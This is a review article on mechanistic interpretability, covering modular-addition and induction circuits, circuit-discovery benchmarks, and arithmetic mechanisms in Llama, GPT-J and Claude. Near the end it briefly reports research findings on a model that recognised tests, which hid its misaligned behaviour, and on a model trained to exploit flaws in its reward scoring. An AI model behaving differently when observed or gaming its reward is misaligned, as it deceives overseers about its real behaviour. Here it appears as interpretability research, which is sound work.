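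The trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, a more familiar measure of curvature, followed almost the same path as the coefficient during this period. The two diverged only after the networks had generalised, when the coefficient kept falling and the trace rose. The coefficient therefore added little for detecting the transition itself.

The theory also needs care. Cullen's team derived a formula for the final coefficient of a network with K neurons and modulus p:

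λ = ½K(3p − 1)

For 1,024 neurons and a modulus of 53, this gives about 80,900. Their formula for the memorising stage gives at most ½pK, or about 27,100. Taken literally, the formulas predict a higher coefficient after generalisation, but in the experiments it fell. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also describe the final formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. In the experiments, the final coefficient did grow in proportion to both K and p, as predicted.

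The coefficient's growth with K suggests that wider networks spread the computation over more neurons. If a wide network contained the same solution as a narrow one, plus neurons that did nothing, the extra width should not raise the coefficient. Yip and colleagues' account of the MLP layer gives one way the computation could spread, since extra neurons supply more rectangles for the same integral.

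Lakkapragada tried to predict when a network would grok, hypothesizing that the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy, which combines the loss with the learning coefficient. Only 168 of the 500 networks grokked. Among these, a line fitted to the logarithm of the delay explained little of the variation. Its slope had the sign that Lakkapragada calls consistent with the hypothesis, but this is weak support because the paper's definition of the free-energy change and its description of that change have opposite signs. In a second toy system, changing the method of detecting transitions reversed the slope.

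### Grouping heads by how they respond to data

A related method estimates how each attention head would respond if the training data changed slightly. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to the same kind of two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues had used. They made small random changes to one head's weights and recorded how the loss on a particular token varied with the overall loss. They call the result a susceptibility. Relative to the average, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

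Repeating this for many tokens gives a table with a column for each head. The team then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each layer separately. Earlier work had identified the induction circuit in this model as two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one head that attends to the current token.

The second-largest pattern separated exactly these five heads from the other 11 and linked them to text in which an unusual pair of tokens repeats. The same split appeared in all four training runs. If each head's sign in the pattern were random, the correct split in both layers would occur about once in 16,000 attempts.

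However, this pattern accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The largest pattern, which reflects where words begin and end, accounted for more than 95% in each. The method did find the induction circuit, but someone who did not know what to look for might have ignored such a small component. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) later averaged susceptibilities over each kind of text pattern and followed them through training. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the approach can reveal internal structure in very small language models.

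### Measures that assume the answer

Some studies use a known circuit to design a measure, then apply it to networks whose circuits nobody has worked out. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, with networks trained on other calculations modulo 97, including subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as a² + b².

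One measure is the fraction of sine and cosine components in a weight matrix that are at least half as large as the largest component of the same type. With 48 frequencies there are 96 components, so a network that relied equally on five frequencies would score 10/96, or about 0.10. The other measure compares the sizes of the sine and cosine at each frequency and is low when one is much larger than the other. Both measures tended to fall as networks generalised, but which was more useful depended on the operation.

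The measures worked well for operations closely related to addition. For some polynomials, the patterns for addition and multiplication appeared together. For polynomials that do not factorise, the networks often failed to generalise, and no clear pattern appeared.

Using a transform suited to addition can make a network's solution to multiplication look like a different kind of solution, as "The Discrete-Log Clock" showed. Furuta and colleagues had earlier used such a transform and found that networks trained on multiplication used every frequency, mostly as cosines.

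Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's "Fourier fraction" relies on a weaker assumption, since it does not presuppose the Clock, the Pizza or a small number of frequencies. They average each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, then calculate the fraction of the neurons' total variation that these averages account for. The score is 1 if every neuron's activation depends only on a + b, and 0 if each neuron's averages are all the same. But a network with one neuron for each possible sum would also score 1, so the score measures how clearly the neurons represent the answer and gives little information about how the network computes it.

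Researchers also use the known solution to check training methods. Sager and colleagues compared a network trained with their standard method to one trained with an adjusted version. They ranked the input frequencies by the size of the first-layer weights, kept or removed the largest ones, and compared the effect with that of 20 random choices. This control matters because removing any frequencies might do some damage. Both networks relied on their leading frequencies, but the adjusted one spread its reliance over more of them.

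### When the answer key is incomplete

The textbook induction circuit leaves out connections that trained heads use. In the model that ACDC searched, causal scrubbing tests suggest that the textbook circuit preserves only about a third of the benefit the induction heads provide. If the textbook circuit had five connections and a method returned those five plus ten others that also contribute, two thirds of its answer would count as wrong. A method that returned only the textbook five would get a perfect score, even though its circuit worked much less well.

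The usual scores for identifying induction heads have the same weakness. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) removed the second-layer heads of a small transformer one at a time. Only one removal did serious damage, and the head removed had a low induction score. A reference circuit chosen by this score would have left out the most important head.

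More than one circuit may also solve the same task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* trained a three-layer transformer with one head in each layer on a task that it could solve only by induction. Three competing induction circuits could form, presumably one for each pair of layers, and the starting weights influenced which one the network learned. A fair test of an interpretability method would have to establish which circuit the network had learned before grading the method on it.

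Researchers disagree about the intermediate steps of the modular addition circuit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied principal component analysis to a network that earlier researchers had classified as a Clock and found a disc, the shape expected of a Pizza. If this had been a test of principal component analysis, the method would have failed by the original label but passed by their account. Scoring the network's output does not settle the disagreement, because the Clock and Pizza formulas fit each other's logits fairly well.

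A safer test would require only what the competing accounts agree on. For modular addition, a method should recover the important frequencies and show that the output depends on waves in a + b − c. For induction, it should find heads that attend to the token after an earlier match and show that these heads depend on information about the preceding token. Researchers should check any other result by intervention before counting it as a mistake.

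### Networks built to contain a known circuit

One way to know a network's full circuit in advance is to build the network from a program. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled networks. One calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x", and its reference circuit has 10 connections. The other reverses a list, and its reference circuit has 15.

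ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly on both when it used activations from other inputs. The team also had to scramble the position encodings in the replacement inputs. Each position has the same encoding in every input, so swapping inputs leaves the encodings unchanged and makes the parts that depend only on position look irrelevant. The same problem could affect previous-token heads, which often use position to locate the previous token.

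Conmy's team found that the settings that worked best on compiled networks did not work best on a trained four-layer transformer that fills in variable names in Python documentation. At the same threshold, using values from other prompts gave a circuit with 98 connections and a divergence of 0.67, while using zeros gave one with 177 connections and a much worse divergence of 3.35. Compiled weights are far tidier than trained ones, so tuning a method only on compiled networks could make it worse on trained networks.

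InterpBench trains its networks in a way that forces particular parts to carry out the steps of a chosen program. The intended circuit is therefore known, and the weights are less artificial than Tracr's. However, this approach cannot test whether a method would recognise a solution that training found without that constraint.

Another alternative is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, the name-completing circuit mentioned earlier. If a sentence introduces John and Mary and then Mary gives something away, the circuit favours "John" as the recipient. GPT-2 Small is a language model trained in the ordinary way, and benchmarks such as MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) use the circuit. Researchers originally identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as part of it.

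This reference circuit is also incomplete. In Conmy and colleagues' version, the circuit has 1,041 connections and gives the correct name a logit 3.24 higher than the wrong one, compared with 4.11 for the full model. At one threshold, ACDC found nine heads, all from the known circuit, but missed the heads that lower the probability of the correct name. When the search was set to maximise the correct name's lead, it could not find these heads at any threshold, because removing them improves the score. With a different objective and a low threshold, it found them, along with several heads that the original analysis had not mentioned. The team could not be sure whether such extra heads were the algorithm's mistakes or human omissions, and warned that its "ground truth" was not fully reliable.

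*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this research, ran six discovery algorithms on the same task and compared the 15 highest-ranked parts from each with 15 heads from the known circuit. Several algorithms concentrated on the expected heads. Another, CD-T, scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of whether its circuit preserved the model's behaviour, yet its top 15 parts included none of the expected heads. Twelve were MLP layers and three were other attention heads. Because the reference lists only attention heads, an algorithm that emphasises MLP layers scores badly on this comparison even if those layers matter.

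### How standard the two circuits are

Researchers widely use both circuits as examples. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call modular addition "a standard testbed for toy interpretability research", and many of the field's studies of grokking, geometry and group operations start from it. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in their survey's chapters on extracting features, finding circuits and learning dynamics.

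The induction and modular addition circuits are less established as benchmarks with an agreed score. Conmy and colleagues listed five tasks with known end-to-end circuits, including the two compiled programs and the indirect-object task. They listed induction separately because they had no full reference circuit for it. CircuitKIT used the indirect-object circuit to test whether algorithms recover a known mechanism. Studies of induction and modular addition use different architectures, moduli, training data and measures of success, so their results can rarely be used to rank methods directly. Barez and colleagues discuss the need for standardised evaluation in their survey, and that need applies even to these two circuits.

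## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Large language models represent numbers partly as points on circles and use these circles to add, as the small modular-addition network does. But their circles suit decimal notation, and they also estimate the size of the answer by other means. Induction heads occur in large models too, where they matter most for copying. Researchers disagree about whether such similarities justify studying tiny networks, and about whether anyone can fully reverse engineer a large one.

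### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three language models with about 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J, a Fourier transform of the residual stream after the first layer showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, meaning that they repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. (Frequency 14 in the modulo 113 network has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07.) The vectors for 0 to 99 also moved steadily in one direction as the numbers grew. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number with a helix made of one line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 partly because that wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

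To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they replaced the model's internal vector for one of the numbers being added. In the prompt 20 + 5, for example, they could replace the vector at "20" with the helix formula's vector for 30 and measure how much the logit of 35 rose. For comparison, they also tried the model's actual vector for the new number and three other approximations. The table shows the average rise at the layer where it was largest.

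| Inserted vector | Addition | Subtracting 23 | Dividing by 5, ignoring remainders | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vector | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the actual vector's effect, and most of that comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For division and multiplication, the nine general-purpose directions work better than the helix, which suggests that the model's vectors contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

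GPT-J's attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then move the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only 1% of the model's neurons and replaced the rest with their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of the kept neurons with fitted lines and waves preserved about three quarters of that performance.

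Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock. Their evidence for a helix in a + b is good, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines. A Pizza network also produces waves in a + b, so the waves do not show which method a language model uses. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, possibly because its MLP layers are designed differently.

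### Last digits and rough sizes

Anthropic studied addition in its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method that does not look for waves. Its analysis, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, examines how the model answers "36+59=". The researchers used a transcoder to break down the computation of all the model's MLP layers into features, then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

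The graph contained several parallel paths. In one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the rough size and the last digit give 95.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. The paths are therefore largely separate, although the graph does not predict every result exactly.

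A last-digit feature repeats every ten numbers, so it is consistent with a circle of period 10. This supports the findings about circles, because Anthropic's method could have found only features with no regular period. It also found some that waves describe poorly, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95.

The analysis also shows why the model needs an intermediate step. Before the nonlinear function, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The same limit applies to the neurons in modular-addition networks with constant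 attention, which is one reason those networks need many neurons to produce clean waves in a + b.

In a companion paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic found that Claude uses the same features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

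The researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but the graph showed no sign of that method. The graph is incomplete, however. Even the largest transcoder for this model had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Language models do modular addition when they answer questions about calendars and clocks. For example, six months after August is February, because 8 + 6 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Models also represent the months as points on a circle, so a researcher familiar with the small networks might expect language models to find the answer by rotating around that circle.

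*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does month arithmetic with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converts the sum to a month. For example, it computes 14, then converts 14 to February. It handles weekdays and hours the same way.

The team first located the step that combines the two inputs. They searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, copying the values along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, this copying worked more than 95% of the time for both inputs. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and copying the answer began to work.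 The search pointed to the same layer for ordinary addition.

The team then swapped results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying the result of a month question into an addition prompt gave the ordinary sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never made the model name a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers even though the answer to both is March, so the copied result could not have been only a position on a circle of twelve months.

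Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but for questions like this the swaps recovered the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. Some of the model's mistakes therefore come after the addition. The team did not work out how the model converts a sum into a month.

### Six circles for decimal numbers

Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in all four tasks. Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the research, explains in *a geometric calculator* that each circle only has to supply the sum modulo its own period. For 6 + 8, the circles of periods 5 and 10 both give 4, and the circle of period 20 gives 14. The model therefore does solve small modular-addition problems, but the moduli come from decimal notation, not the calendar.

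The next table illustrates how the circles work together. It uses the modulo 113 network's scoring rule with equal weight on each period, which simplifies what Llama does.

| Distance from right answer | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
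| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The short periods separate neighbouring numbers, and the long ones separate numbers with the same last digit. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each of these circles. This would explain why the swaps sometimes produced a sum exactly 100 too large. Sums in the calendar tasks are small, so the model does not need the hundreds digit.

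A single frequency can in principle identify the answer in the modulo 113 network, but a circle of period 10 in Llama cannot. The small network's frequencies also differed between training runs, because no frequency is more useful than another when the modulus is prime. For a language model, periods of 2, 5 and 10 are especially useful because numbers are written in decimal.

The neurons partly resemble those in the modulo 113 network. Layer 18's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they zeroed all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%, mostly because of sums with two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. The 28 neurons fall into groups that each work at one period, as most neurons in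 the modulo 113 network do. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing these two shifted probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

Llama's neurons can also multiply more directly than ReLU neurons. Each one computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum responded to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the number being added. In ordinary addition, both sums responded to both numbers.

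The evidence that the model uses the waves is good but incomplete. The team found the directions for the waves using only ordinary addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. But to change the answers reliably, the team had to make the waves ten times as strong as the model's own, probably because other information in the model counteracts the change. The team studied only one model and does not assume that others work the same way.

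### Why small networks may be a poor guide

Some doubts about small networks concern how researchers choose what to study. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) discusses the problem of cherry-picked results. Modular addition is open to this objection because sines and cosines solve it exactly, whereas most tasks people give language models have no exact solution for researchers to look for. Even among one-layer transformers that had learned modular addition, most failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings.

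A second reason for doubt is the amount of manual work involved. People worked out both small circuits largely by hand, and large models still require such work despite better tools. The Anthropic researchers grouped and labelled the features involved in computing 36 + 59 themselves because no automatic grouping method was good enough. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

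Small networks also avoid one of the main difficulties of large ones. A large model can represent many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers chose that number, so it isn't a count of what the model represents, but it gives an idea of the scale of the problem. The modulo 113 network has far more neurons than directions that matter, so a method can do well on modular addition without having to separate overlapping features.

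Large models also tend to have several ways of reaching an answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that these models' outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that different combinations of them can perform the same task. The paths for 36 + 59 are a simple example. In the modulo 113 network, by contrast, discarding everything except the key waves improved the result. In a large model, a correct account of one mechanism may be of little use for predicting what the model will do when other mechanisms favor a different answer.

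### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has given up full reverse engineering as its main goal. In the introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition and self-repair, in which other parts of a model make up for a part that researchers remove. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant error, and the team sees no sign that this error will disappear. Current models also produce long chains of reasoning and use outside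 tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace to a single pass through the network.

The team's main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Without needing a full account of the model, the researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than those from sparse autoencoders.

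Google DeepMind recommends choosing tasks with measurable results and trying simple methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda also argued for testing ideas on today's models. The team is wary of toy models and even GPT-2 Small, because researchers may end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that projects on these models can be good if they have a convincing link to a practical goal. It also wants ambitious work to continue, and calls it one bet among several.

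*an ambitious vision for interpretability*, written in a personal capacity by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the original goal. It compares simple tests of a model's behaviour to debugging by printing a few values, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

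As evidence of progress, the post compares circuits for two behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The indirect-object circuit from 2022 contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. OpenAI's researchers explained the other behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons in a model trained so that each part has few connections, and they checked the circuit with a somewhat stricter ablation. This is an improvement, but they had to train new models that were easier to understand. The post acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in these models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures its author can think of.

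The post argues that small models are a route to larger ones because fully understanding GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2. One commenter wants to start even smaller, with one-layer models, and move up only after understanding them completely. Another thinks people can't fully understand a large model because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. That commenter adds that if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is unclear how this differs from the pragmatic approach.

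Other defenders worry about how a pragmatic field would judge its results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, work will survive because it passed that test, whether or not it produced understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because people designed the training process, not the algorithms it produces.

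Expectations at the AI companies vary too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that for decades most people thought it was impossible to understand what happens inside these models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which opposes the whole project, reports that Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Barez and colleagues list the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six research orientations. Much of the dispute is about where more effort would do the most good, and neither DeepMind's post nor OpenAI's researcher claims that the other approach has no value.

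### What a pass or a fail on a small circuit means

The claim that a method is suspect if it fails on a small, well-understood circuit is easy to confuse with the claim that a method that succeeds there will also work on a large model.

The first claim has good support. It is easy to catch a misleading method in a small network. Sager and colleagues did so when they showed that a good fit to the logits does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Anyone who relies on a similar fit in a large language model, where the problem would have been hard to discover, now has a specific reason to look for further evidence.

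A method's failure on a small network is not conclusive, because the accepted account of the circuit may be incomplete, as it is for induction heads. The method may also depend on something that the small network lacks. For example, a method that compares a model's responses to many kinds of text has little to compare in a network whose only inputs are sums.

The second claim is much weaker, and the months are a good counterexample. In the small networks, circles in the embeddings are a useful clue to how the network adds. In Llama, the months also form a circle, but the model does not use it to add. At the position where the model gives its answer, the team could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. A researcher who relied on the shape of the embeddings would have inferred the wrong algorithm. Interventions that swapped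 results between months and ordinary sums showed what the model had computed.

The small network was still useful as a source of hypotheses. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nanda and colleagues' work as a reason to look for waves, as does Feucht's team, and both groups found them. This approach carries some risk of bias, because researchers who look for waves may overlook everything else. Anthropic's results reduce that concern for the last digit, but they also include features that track a number's rough size, which nobody would have predicted from a network that adds modulo 113.

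Tests with a partly known answer are also possible in large models. Researchers can train a goal into a language model and see whether others can discover it, an exercise that Google DeepMind recommends. Anthropic's companion paper examined a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring used to train chatbots. For example, the scoring favored poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the features related to the flaws, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In such tests, researchers know what the model has learned but not how its weights implement it, so checking the description of a mechanism step by step still requires a network whose mechanism they already know.
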